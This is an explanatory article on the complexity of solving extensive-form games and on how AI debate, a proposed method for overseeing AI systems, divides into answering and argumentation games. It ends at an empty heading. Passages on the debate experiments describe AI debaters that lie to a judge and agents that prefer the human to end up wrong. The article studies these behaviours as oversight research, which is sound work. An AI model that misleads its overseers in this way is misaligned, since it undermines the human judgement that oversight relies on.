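# The Computational Complexity of Solving Extensive-Form Games, and of the Simpler Games Used in AI Debate

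## Game trees, strategies and what it means to solve a game

An extensive-form game is a mathematical model of a situation in which players move in turn. It consists of a tree of possible moves and a record of what each player knows when they move. Chess, poker and bridge all fit the model. John von Neumann gave an early definition in 1928, and Harold Kuhn extended it in 1953 to roughly the form game theorists use today.

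The computational complexity of these games is how the time or memory a computer needs to find good play increases as the games grow. For some kinds of game, a single pass through the tree is enough. For others, nobody knows an efficient method, and most researchers doubt that one exists. For a few, mathematicians have proved that none exists. The difficulty depends on what the players see and remember, whether their interests are opposed, and whether the computer receives the whole tree or only the rules.

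The complexity of solving extensive-form games bears on AI safety through AI debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue before a judge. In 2019 Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey noted that debate's two stages belong to well-understood subclasses of these games, which have simpler solution methods. This section first describes the general model, which is needed to understand their observation.

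### The parts of the tree

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, build the definition from five parts:

- a rooted tree, whose branches carry the names of actions; play starts at the root and stops at a leaf;
- a set of players, plus an extra "player" called chance, with one of them assigned to move at each position that is not a leaf;
- a fixed probability distribution over the available actions at every chance position;
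- a payoff $u_i(z)$ for each player $i$ at each leaf $z$;
- a division of each player's positions into information sets.

An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. Every position in the group must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to tell positions apart. The player must also make the same choice, or randomize with the same probabilities, at all of them. The players know the whole tree but may not know where in it they are.

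The discussion that follows uses a small example adapted from a penalty shoot-out in the same paper. A goalkeeper decides to dive left or right. A shooter then picks a side twice, once before the referee's whistle and once just before kicking. The shooter scores only if both picks match and the keeper has gone the other way. The shooter gets 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise, and the keeper gets the negative of that, so the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss.

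The tree has fifteen positions. The keeper moves at the root. The shooter moves at the two positions after the dive (L and R) and at the four positions after the first pick (Ll, Lr, Rl and Rr), where the capital letter gives the dive and the small letter the pick. The other eight positions are leaves, and only two of them are goals (dive left and two picks of right, or dive right and two picks of left). The example has no chance move, but if a coin decided the dive, the root would be a chance move with probability 1/2 on each branch.

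Once every player has chosen a strategy, the probability of reaching each leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. A player's expected payoff is the sum, over all leaves, of the leaf's probability times the player's payoff there.

### What the shooter sees and remembers

Nothing in the tree so far fixes what the shooter knows. Four different groupings of the same six positions give four rather different games.

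If each position is its own information set, the shooter sees the dive and remembers the first pick. The game then has perfect information and is trivial, because the shooter sends the ball to the empty side and always scores.

If the keeper's dive is hidden, the shooter cannot tell L from R, so these two positions form one information set. When kicking, the shooter remembers their first pick but still has not seen the dive, so the information sets are {Ll, Rl} and {Lr, Rr}. The shooter no longer has perfect information but does have perfect recall. A player with perfect recall may miss other players' moves but never forgets what they knew or did. The test for perfect recall uses a list, for each position, of the player's own information sets along the path to it, in order, with the action the player took at each. The player has perfect recall if, within each of their information sets, every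 position has the same list. Ll and Rl pass, since both have the list "first decision, left".

If the shooter also forgets the first pick, all four later positions merge into one information set, {Ll, Lr, Rl, Rr}, while {L, R} stays as it was. The test now fails, because Ll and Lr share a set although the shooter did different things on the way to them. But the shooter still knows that one pick has happened, and no play passes through the same information set twice. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, call this condition multi-agent perfect recall, because the same tree can also describe two teammates, one who picks before the whistle and one who kicks, who share a payoff but cannot communicate. Each teammate remembers everything they have seen, but the team, taken as one player, forgets. Li and colleagues therefore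 treat two-player games with multi-agent perfect recall and games between two such teams as the same thing.

Finally, if all six positions are merged into one information set, the shooter does not know whether they are picking a side for the first time or the second. This is absent-mindedness, where a single path through the tree passes through the same information set more than once. A game has multi-agent perfect recall exactly when it has no absent-mindedness.

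Perfect information implies perfect recall, which implies multi-agent perfect recall. Neither converse holds, as the shooter example shows. Some authors use "imperfect recall" only for absent-mindedness, but here it means that a player, including the team whose members cannot confer, can forget something they once knew or did.

Some kinds of forgetting are milder than absent-mindedness. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, distinguish a player who forgets only their own actions (A-loss recall) from one who forgets a signal, meaning something they observed. The shooter who forgets the first pick has A-loss recall, whereas a shooter who saw the dive before the whistle but forgot it by the kick would have lost a signal.

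Tewolde and colleagues give good examples of why computer models should include forgetting, even though it may look like a purely human weakness. Designers of poker programs make the program forget unimportant parts of the past to shrink a huge game to a manageable size, and the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em relied on this. Privacy rules can also require a system to discard data. If many copies of one program act without sharing what they observe, their designer faces the same problem as the coach of the two shooters.

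### Plans, lotteries and Kuhn's theorem

A pure strategy fixes one action at every information set of the player, including sets that the player's own earlier choices make unreachable. A player with $k$ information sets and two actions at each has $2^k$ pure strategies, because the action at each set can be chosen independently of the others. The shooter with perfect information has six sets and 64 strategies. Hiding the dive leaves three sets and eight strategies, forgetting the pick leaves two sets and four strategies, and the absent-minded shooter has one set and two strategies, always left and always right.

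A player can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, the player draws one complete plan at random before the game and follows it throughout. A behaviour strategy instead gives a separate probability distribution over actions at each information set, and the player draws an action each time they reach one.

A mixed strategy over $2^k$ plans takes $2^k - 1$ numbers to describe, while a behaviour strategy with two actions at each of $k$ information sets takes $k$. When $k = 30$, the mixed strategy takes over a billion numbers and the behaviour strategy takes 30. It therefore matters a good deal whether a player loses anything by using behaviour strategies.

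By Kuhn's theorem (1953), a player with perfect recall can use behaviour strategies instead of mixed strategies without losing anything. Bonanno's *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states that for every mixed strategy of such a player, some behaviour strategy produces the same probabilities over the leaves, however the others play. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states that perfect recall holds if and only if every mixed strategy has such a counterpart.

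The construction behind the useful direction is short. Let $\sigma(s)$ be the probability that the mixed strategy draws plan $s$. For an information set $I$, consider the plans that lead towards $I$, meaning those that agree with the player's own earlier moves on the way there. At $I$, play action $a$ with probability

$$\beta(a \mid I) = \frac{\text{total } \sigma(s) \text{ of plans that lead towards } I \text{ and choose } a \text{ there}}{\text{total } \sigma(s) \text{ of plans that lead towards } I}.$$

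(If the denominator is zero, any lottery will do.) With perfect recall, the player has made the same earlier moves at every position in $I$, so the fraction involves the same plans at each of them and the formula makes sense. When these fractions are multiplied along a path, each numerator cancels the next denominator, because the plans that lead towards the player's next information set are exactly those that led towards the current one and chose the action taken. The product is the total probability of the plans that agree with all the player's moves on the path, which is what the mixed strategy would have given.

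In the shoot-out, one mixed strategy draws "left both times" or "right both times" with probability 1/2 each. For the shooter with perfect recall, the formula gives a fair coin flip at the first pick and then a certain repeat of that pick, which produces the same results as the mixed strategy. For the shooter who forgets the first pick, every plan leads towards the single later information set, and the formula gives a fair coin flip there too. The two flips are independent, so half the time the shooter changes sides and misses. No other behaviour strategy reproduces the mixed strategy's results, because the second pick cannot depend on the first.

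The table gives the largest expected payoff that the shooter can guarantee against every dive.

| Shooter's condition | Information sets | Pure strategies | Best pure | Best behaviour | Best mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect information | 6 | 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect recall, dive hidden | 3 | 8 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Forgets the first pick | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Absent-minded | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

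The 1/4 in the third row follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the shooter picks left with probability $p$ before the whistle and $q$ at the kick, the chance of a goal is $pq$ against a dive to the right and $(1-p)(1-q)$ against a dive to the left. Since $\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)} \le 1$, the smaller chance is at most 1/4, and the shooter achieves this with $p = q = 1/2$.

Behaviour strategies can also produce outcomes that mixed strategies cannot, but only when the player is absent-minded. An absent-minded shooter who tosses a coin at every request goes left and then right a quarter of the time. A mixed strategy never produces that sequence, because it only randomises between "always left" and "always right". If the rules gave a payoff of 1 for changing sides, whatever the keeper did, every pure or mixed strategy would earn 0, while tossing the coin would earn 1/2 on average.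 Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that absent-mindedness can therefore make randomising valuable even to a player with no opponent. A lone player with perfect recall never has a strict reason to randomise. More generally, Li and colleagues state that every behaviour strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy exactly when the player has multi-agent perfect recall.

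Which kind of strategy suits a forgetful player depends on what the game models. Two teammates can carry out a mixed strategy if they can agree on a shared random signal before the match. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) reject mixed strategies for a single player who forgets, arguing that sticking to one randomly drawn plan would itself be a kind of memory.

### What counts as a solution

"Solving a game" can refer to several different tasks, so calling a class of games easy or hard to solve means little without specifying the task.

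One task is to compute the value. For a player facing an opponent, this usually means the maxmin value, the largest expected payoff that the player can guarantee whatever the opponent does:

$$v = \max_{s} \min_{t} U(s,t),$$

where $s$ ranges over the player's strategies, $t$ over the opponent's, and $U$ is the player's expected payoff. The table shows why one has to state which strategies $s$ may be. The forgetful shooter's maxmin value is 0, 1/4 or 1/2 according to the answer.

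A more limited task is to decide whether the value reaches a given threshold. Complexity theory mostly works with yes-or-no questions like this, and Li and colleagues use one: given a game and a number $m$, is the maxmin value in pure strategies at least $m$? Little is lost by asking only threshold questions, because their answers let us approximate the value by binary search. Each question halves the interval, so twenty questions locate a value between 0 and 1 to within a millionth.

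Another task is to produce an optimal strategy. For pure strategies, we can do this by repeatedly asking the threshold question once we know the game's value. At each of the player's information sets in turn, we delete all actions but one and ask whether the value has dropped. If it has, we try keeping a different action instead. The actions left at the end form an optimal strategy, and the number of questions is at most the number of actions in the game.

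A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game with mixed strategies, two strategies form an equilibrium exactly when each is a maxmin strategy for its player. With imperfect recall, however, an equilibrium in behaviour strategies may not exist. Take the shooter who forgets the first pick. The shooter's best reply to any keeper is to pick the same side both times, because tossing an independent coin for each pick risks a change of sides. The keeper's best reply is to dive to that side, but the shooter then does better by switching to the other, so no pair of strategies is an equilibrium. A natural question about such games is therefore whether an equilibrium exists. In games where one must exist but interests are not strictly opposed, complexity classes for yes-or-no questions poorly fit the problem of finding it,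 so theorists use other classes, chiefly PPAD.

Exact solutions can also be awkward because they may involve irrational numbers. Suppose a goal on the right is worth 2, a goal on the left is still worth 1, and the shooter is absent-minded. Picking left with probability $p$ guarantees the smaller of $p^2$ and $2(1-p)^2$. The best choice makes them equal, at $p = 2 - \sqrt{2}$, which can't be written exactly as a fraction or a finite decimal. Tewolde and colleagues found in 2023 that optimal probabilities can be irrational even with a single player. This is one reason to study approximate solutions. In an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating alone, and an $\epsilon$-optimal strategy falls short of the best by at most $\epsilon$.

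With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a problem can be hard when $\epsilon$ must be exponentially small in the size of the game, but easy when $\epsilon$ can be larger. The larger $\epsilon$ might be polynomially small or a constant such as 1/100.

### Tree size and rule size

Running time is meaningful only relative to the length of the input, and a game can be given as input in two very different ways. Tree size counts the positions in the tree and the digits in the payoffs and chance probabilities. Rule size is the length of a set of rules from which a computer could generate the tree. Chess programs, for example, are given the rules and not the full tree.

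The shoot-out's rules can be written in one line with three yes-or-no variables, $x_1$ for the dive and $x_2, x_3$ for the two picks. The shooter gets 1 if $x_2 = x_3 \neq x_1$. The description also lists, for each variable, the earlier variables that the player who sets it can see. With perfect information, the shooter sees $x_1$ when choosing $x_2$, and both $x_1$ and $x_2$ when choosing $x_3$. With perfect recall and a hidden dive, the shooter sees nothing when choosing $x_2$ and only $x_2$ when choosing $x_3$. If the dive is hidden and the shooter forgets the first pick, both lists are empty. Li and colleagues call this type of description a compact Boolean game. It cannot express the absent-minded shooter, because each pick has its own variable and the shooter always knows which one is being set.

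With $n$ yes-or-no moves, the example's rules grow roughly in proportion to $n$, as long as the payoff formula stays short, but its tree has $2^{n+1} - 1$ positions, which is more than $10^{30}$ for $n = 100$. An algorithm that visits each position once therefore takes time linear in the size of the tree but exponential in the size of the rules. Tree size is the better measure for games whose trees are small enough to store, and rule size is better for most games that people actually play. Either measure requires a family of games that grows without limit, such as draughts on an $n \times n$ board, because a program could in principle look up the solution to any single finite game.

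### Complexity classes and reductions

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them. Below, "polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$, and "exponential" means bounded by 2 raised to a fixed power of $n$, such as $2^{n^2}$.

- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.
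- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time; a pure strategy that meets the threshold often serves as such a proof.
- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, or more exactly its half $\Sigma_2^P$, contains questions of the form "is there a short $x$ such that for every short $y$ a quick check succeeds?", for instance whether some plan withstands every counter-plan.
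- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time.
- NEXP is the exponential version of NP, where the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time.

Each class in the chain P, NP, $\Sigma_2^P$, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP contains the one before it. Like NP, coNP contains P and is contained in $\Sigma_2^P$.

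Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, since one can translate A's instances into B's and solve those. So if A has no fast algorithm, neither does B. To show that a type of game is hard, one therefore translates a problem already known to be hard into a game of that type. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

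Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that tens of thousands of seemingly unrelated problems reduce to one another, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does. These problems include finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another, colouring a map with three colours and satisfying a logical formula.

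### Which classes are known to differ

If one complexity class contains another, the two may still be equal. The two separations that matter for games, P ≠ EXP and NP ≠ NEXP, are both proven.

A diagonal argument proves that P differs from EXP. Let D be a program that takes the text of another program, runs that program on that same text for up to exponentially many steps, and returns the opposite answer if the program finishes in time. D runs in exponential time, so the question it answers is in EXP. Suppose some polynomial-time program gave the same answer as D on every input. Adding enough useless lines to its text would make the input long enough for D's exponential step limit to exceed the program's running time. D would then finish the simulation and return the opposite answer, which is a contradiction, so no polynomial-time program can answer D's question. Separating NP from NEXP takes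 a subtler argument, because swapping "yes" and "no" in a program that quickly checks proofs does not produce a quick proof check for the opposite answer.

The two theorems make some hardness results about games unconditional. If a type of game is EXP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists. The same is true of NEXP-hard games, because P is contained in NP and NP is not equal to NEXP. Hardness for NP, coNP, $\Sigma_2^P$ or PSPACE is weaker evidence that no such algorithm exists, because nobody has proved that any of these classes differs from P. Since P is not equal to EXP, at least one inclusion in the chain from P through NP, $\Sigma_2^P$ and PSPACE to EXP must be strict, but nobody knows which. It is also unknown whether NP equals coNP and whether EXP equals NEXP. Most researchers believe that all these classes are different.

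P versus NP remains open as of December 2026, although AI systems settled several related questions that year. The closest was whether VP equals VNP, the counterpart of P versus NP for computations that only add and multiply, and a proof in November showed that they differ. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ but does not expect to live to see a proof. He also cautions that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that if the two differ, existing programs may still handle the instances people care about.

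An NP-hard game has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, but researchers can no longer assume that solving it takes fully exponential time. That assumption rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, needs time exponential in the number of variables $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than $n$. This has made no practical difference so far. OpenAI also published a refutation, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from its parameters that its algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

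## How a debate divides into an answering game and an argumentation game

AI debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to answer or check on their own. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested training two systems to compete in a game. Both receive a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who wins. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem, because the debater who benefits from it will bring it up. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and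 colleagues present as a hypothesis to test. If it holds, training should produce systems that answer honestly, and users can then accept the answers without running the debates.

### The debate game

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) turned this proposal into an extensive-form game. After someone chooses a question, play runs as follows.

1. Chance draws a world $w$ from a fixed probability distribution, and both debaters see it. A world is a full description of whatever might bear on the question.
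2. The debaters simultaneously pick answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ from a set of allowed answers.
3. The debaters alternate in making arguments. The rules fix which arguments a debater may make, given the answers and everything said so far, and when the debate ends.
4. The judge makes one check, which reveals something about the world. The dialogue determines which check it is.
5. Debater 1 receives a payoff $u_1$ between −1 and 1, which depends on the dialogue and the result of the check. Debater 2 receives $-u_1$.
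6. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome of the debate, with ties broken at random.

Kovařík and Carey measure the quality of a debate by how far its outcome is from the truth. The payoffs don't depend on this distance, because the judge doesn't know the truth and so can't directly reward closeness to it.

Kovařík and Carey treat the judge as part of the game's rules, not as a player. A given judge will allow certain arguments, lose patience at a certain point, choose certain checks and reward certain dialogues. The game tree therefore has moves only for chance and the two debaters.

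The debaters choose their answers simultaneously, but a game tree has to put one move after the other. Debater 2's choice therefore goes below debater 1's, and an information set hides what debater 1 picked. With ten allowed answers, that set holds ten positions. Every other information set in the debate holds one position, so the debate lacks perfect information only because the answers are simultaneous. Both debaters have perfect recall.

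### Why the game divides

We can split the debate in two only if we can treat whatever follows a pair of answers as a separate game whose value doesn't depend on the rest of the tree. Four premises make this possible.

When both debaters know the world, no information set contains positions from two different worlds. Each world has a separate subtree, and a debater's choices in one world don't constrain their choices in another.

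**Both answers are public before the arguments begin.** Both debaters know which pair of answers they are arguing about, so no information set joins positions that follow different pairs. An experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests that early commitment also affects who wins. Two programs debated which digit a handwritten image showed. They took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a classifier that saw only those pixels. One program argued for the true digit and the other lied. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the liar could win on any wrong guess by the classifier. Without the commitment, a liar can argue for different digits in different branches of the game tree.

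The debaters take turns and every argument is public, so each of their information sets during the arguments contains a single position. The judge's check adds no uncertainty, because the world and the dialogue determine its result. After each pair of answers, the rest of the debate is therefore a game of perfect information, called the argumentation game.

Each argumentation game has a definite value because the debaters' payoffs are opposed. By the minimax theorem, each player in a finite two-player zero-sum game gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium. Perfect information alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the debater who speaks last would get 1 from either of two arguments, while the opponent would get 0 from one and 1 from the other. Either argument is optimal for the last speaker, so optimal play could leave the opponent with 0 or 1. This can't happen in a zero-sum game,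 because two arguments that are worth the same to one debater are also worth the same to the other.

For a fixed world, let $v(a_1,a_2)$ be the value to debater 1 of the argumentation game that follows the answers $a_1$ and $a_2$. If both debaters will argue optimally, each can treat this value as a payoff received immediately after they answer. The first stage then reduces to a zero-sum matrix game, called the answering game, with a row for each answer debater 1 might give, a column for each answer debater 2 might give, and $v(a_1,a_2)$ in each cell.

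The same reduction works in a wider class of games, which Kovařík and Lisý (2018) had already studied in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search*. In these games, two opponents move simultaneously at every stage and then see each other's moves. Some researchers call them stacked matrix games, because each pair of moves leads either to a payoff or to a further matrix game, whose value fills the corresponding cell of the matrix above. In a debate, only the top game is a real matrix, because below it only one debater at a time has a choice.

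This form of the minimax theorem also requires finitely many answers and arguments, whereas Kovařík and Carey's definition allows arbitrary sets of both. This hardly matters for written debates with a length limit.

### Why a random speaking order makes the matrix symmetric

The debater who speaks last can't be rebutted, which is often an advantage. If debater 1 always opened the arguments, the answering game could therefore favour debater 2. Kovařík and Carey avoid this by randomising the speaking order and treating the debaters equally, so that the payoffs depend on the answers and arguments but not on which debater is numbered 1.

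Let $F(a,b)$ be the value to the first speaker when the first speaker has answered $a$ and the second speaker $b$. Half the time debater 1 speaks first and expects $F(a_1,a_2)$. The other half, debater 2 speaks first and expects $F(a_2,a_1)$, which leaves debater 1 with the negative of that. On average,

$$v(a_1,a_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}F(a_1,a_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}F(a_2,a_1).$$

Swapping the two answers swaps the two terms, so $v(a_2,a_1) = -v(a_1,a_2)$. The debaters' roles are therefore interchangeable, and two debaters who give the same answer each have an expected payoff of 0. Game theorists call such a game symmetric, although the entries of its matrix change sign across the diagonal. The debaters must not learn the speaking order until they have answered, because otherwise they would be playing the matrix $F$ or its reverse, and neither is symmetric in general.

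### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey also define a much simpler debate, called feature debate, modelled on the pixel experiment. A world is an infinite list of numbers $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ between 0 and 1, called features. The question is what value between 0 and 1 some function $f(w)$ takes, and the debaters may answer with any number in that range. In each argument, a debater reveals one feature that neither has revealed before. A randomly chosen debater begins, and each makes $N$ arguments.

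The judge knows the distribution from which chance drew the world. After the $2N$ arguments, the judge's belief $\hat f$ is the expected value of $f$ given the revealed features, and the payoff to debater 1 is

$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|.$$

A debater thus gains from being close to the judge's final belief and from the opponent being far from it.

The model simplifies debate by assuming that debaters can't lie about features, on the grounds that the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check that one feature and punish the liar. It also assumes that the judge updates on each feature as if nobody had selected it strategically.

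In a small example adapted from Kovařík and Carey, each feature is independently 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The function $f$ is 1 if exactly one of the first two features is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the actual world all features are 1, so the correct answer is 0. Each debater makes one argument. The judge ends up assigning probability 3/8 to $f$ being 1 after seeing neither of the first two features, 3/4 after seeing one of them, and 0 after seeing both.

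The debater with the higher answer benefits from a higher belief. If this debater speaks last, the belief ends at 3/4, because they can always arrange for exactly one relevant feature to come out. If they speak first, their best opening is an irrelevant feature. The opponent then reveals another irrelevant one, and the belief stays at 3/8. (Opening with a relevant feature would let the opponent reveal the other and bring the belief down to 0.)

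Suppose debater 1 answers 1/2 and debater 2 answers 0. Debater 1 gets 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4 when speaking first and 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 when speaking last, which averages 3/8. The same calculation for the answers 0, 1/2 and 1 gives debater 1's payoffs in this part of the answering game:

| Debater 1's answer | Against 0 | Against 1/2 | Against 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −3/8 | −1/8 |
| 1/2 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
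| 1 | 1/8 | −1/4 | 0 |

Each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. This property fails if the speaking order is fixed. A debater who always speaks first gets 1/4 by answering 1/2 when the opponent answers 0, but −1/2 by answering 0 when the opponent answers 1/2.

The correct answer, 0, loses to both of the others. Dividing a debate into two stages makes it easier to analyse, but doesn't make the correct answer win. Here, 0 loses because the debate is too short. If each debater could make two arguments, either could reveal both relevant features alone, and 0 would then beat every other answer.

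### What "simpler solution techniques" means

Kovařík and Carey conclude that the answering game and the argumentation game, unlike extensive-form games in general, are "amenable to simpler solution techniques". As a statement about methods, this follows from the four premises. A solver can work backwards through each argumentation tree, put the values into a matrix and solve the matrix, without having to reason about what a debater might have seen or forgotten.

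It is not a statement about running time, since Kovařík and Carey give no bound on the number of steps. They also don't say whether to measure the input by the size of the tree or by the length of the rules. The choice matters because, as in the shoot-out, the tree can be exponentially larger than the rules. With $b$ possible arguments at each of $m$ turns, the tree has $b^m$ leaves. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham note in *Backward Induction* that on arbitrary perfect-information games, no method does better than visiting on the order of $b^m$ positions.

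For example, ten possible answers give 45 pairs of different answers and, with two speaking orders, 90 argumentation trees for a single world. With 20 possible arguments at each of six turns, each tree has 64 million leaves. A computer can handle that, but when the debate is in ordinary English and every sentence is a possible argument, nobody could write out the trees, and probably not the matrix either. So it is fair to call debates "simpler" than other games with trees of the same size. But debates can be very hard relative to the size of their rules, as one would expect from Irving and colleagues' theorem that optimal debate can settle every question in PSPACE.

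### Which changes to the rules break the division

Kovařík and Carey list several ways to make their model more realistic. Some leave the division intact, and others destroy it.

Kovařík and Carey model a judge's interjections as moves by a chance player with a fixed strategy. All four premises still hold if both debaters hear the interjections and know how likely each one is, and the value of an argumentation game is then an average over what the judge might say. Similarly, Kovařík and Lisý leave chance moves out of their stacked matrix games only to keep the notation short. A judge with their own aims would be a third player, so the game would no longer be a contest between two opponents.

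*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested this kind of interaction in one version of its debates, where the judge could ask clarifying questions after each round. The debaters also presented their arguments simultaneously, so neither saw the other's argument until the round was over. This weakens the premise that every argument is public. The argumentation game then lacks perfect information, but if the debaters share the same knowledge, it is still a stacked matrix game with a definite value.

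If one debater sees the other's answer before choosing their own, the four premises still hold, but there is no matrix. The whole debate is a single game of perfect information, which is easier to analyse. Irving and colleagues' vacation example already works this way. They argue that the first debater has to name the best destination because the second would otherwise name a better one. However, the debaters are no longer in symmetric positions. With a random speaking order, whoever answers second can copy the first answer for an expected payoff of 0, and may do better with a different answer. In the small feature debate, the best reply to an answer of 0 is worth at least 3/8.

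Other designs have no symmetric answering stage. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a zero-sum game in which one AI system answers the question and the other disputes the answer. In their pixel experiment, Irving and colleagues decided in advance which program would be honest. Only the half of Kovařík and Carey's observation that concerns the arguments applies to such debates.

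The assumption that debaters have opposed payoffs can fail in two ways. Kovařík and Carey consider dangerous checks, whose side effects could bypass the debate and assign payoffs to the debaters directly. These payoffs need not add up to zero. Debaters may also care about more than winning. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, objects that Kovařík and Carey let the designer choose the debaters' payoffs, and studies agents that want the judge to pick them but also have a slight preference about whether the human ends up with the right answer. The agents answer in turn and see all earlier answers. Working backwards from the last agent, Sornwanee finds that if a question has two possible answers, the agents slightly prefer the human to be wrong, and the evidence slightly favours the truth, then two agents both answer correctly but three all answer incorrectly.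 The game is still solvable, but with two agents the payoffs no longer add up to a constant, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply.

The division is hardest to apply when debaters have only partial knowledge. Kovařík and Carey suggest giving each debater their own imperfect observation of the world, for instance when the question depends on a person's tastes. The premise that both debaters know the world then fails, so an argumentation game no longer has a value of its own.

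*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows why with a coin game. One player sees how a fair coin has landed and either sells it or plays on. Selling is worth \$0.50 if the coin shows heads and −\$0.50 if it shows tails. If the player plays on, an opponent who hasn't seen the coin guesses the side, and the player wins \$1 if the guess is wrong and loses \$1 if it is right. The opponent's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time, which makes playing on exactly as good as selling for either side of the coin. If we swap the two selling prices, the best strategy is to guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing stage has the same rules, so solving that stage requires knowing what the player could have got by selling.

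Choosing an answer in a debate corresponds to choosing whether to sell or play on. If debater 1 has evidence that debater 2 lacks, debater 1's answer is a hint about that evidence. How much it reveals depends on what debater 1 would have answered with different evidence, which in turn depends on the payoffs from answers that debater 1 didn't give. A solver therefore can't fill in the matrix before solving it. This problem arises because the debaters know different things. If both make the same imperfect observation, and each sees whatever the other learns later, the division still works, with expected payoffs given their shared knowledge in place of payoffs in a known world.

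A debate that satisfies all four premises in theory may not satisfy them in practice. Irving and colleagues remark in a footnote that limited-capacity models can make a perfect-information game act like one with imperfect information. A neural network that can't tell two long dialogues apart must respond to both in the same way, as if they belonged to one information set.

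## Perfect information and backward induction

Once both debaters have answered, the rest of the debate is a game of perfect information, like chess or backgammon. One method, backward induction, solves all such games. It starts at the leaves of the tree and works up, giving each position $x$ a value $V(x)$, the payoff player 1 can expect from there if both sides play optimally. In a zero-sum game the rules are:

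- at a leaf, $V$ is player 1's payoff;
- where player 1 moves, $V$ is the largest value among the positions directly below;
- where player 2 moves, $V$ is the smallest of those values;
- where chance moves, $V$ is their average, weighted by the probabilities.

In the shoot-out where the shooter sees the keeper's pick, the four outcomes have the values 0 (Ll), 1 (Lr), 1 (Rl) and 0 (Rr). The shooter chooses the better outcome after each pick, so L and R both get the value 1. The shooter therefore scores whichever side the keeper picks at the root.

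### Why it works and what it costs

To prove the method correct, we show that from every position $x$, player 1 has a strategy that guarantees an average payoff of at least $V(x)$, and player 2 has a strategy that keeps player 1's average payoff to at most $V(x)$. The claim is immediate at a leaf. Suppose it holds for every position directly below $x$.

If player 1 moves at $x$, they can go to the next position with the largest value and follow the strategy that guarantees it. Whichever position $y$ player 1 chooses, player 2 has a strategy that holds player 1 to $V(y)$, which is at most $V(x)$. The same argument with the roles swapped covers player 2's moves. If chance moves, each player follows their strategy for the position that results, and their guarantees average to $V(x)$. Repeating this step up to the root shows that $V$ at the root is the maxmin value and that neither player needs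 to randomise.

A tree with $m$ positions has $m-1$ branches. Backward induction uses each branch once, for a comparison or, below a chance move, for a multiplication and an addition, so the number of steps is linear in the size of the tree. Li and colleagues credit the result for games with chance moves to Ballard (1983). *The \*-Minimax Search Procedure for Trees Containing Chance Nodes* deals with games like backgammon, where both players see every roll of the dice. Chance moves cause no difficulty in these games; the difficulty in the coin game of the previous section came from one player not seeing the coin.

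The proof works because a plan for one subtree never restricts the plan for another. Player 2 needs a reply to every move player 1 might make, but can prepare each reply separately, so a solver can deal with each subtree without knowing how play got there. Brown and Sandholm note that nearly every program for perfect-information games relies on this property, including those that beat the best humans at chess and Go. They add that it allowed researchers to solve checkers completely by splitting it into smaller independent games.

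### What one shared information set destroys

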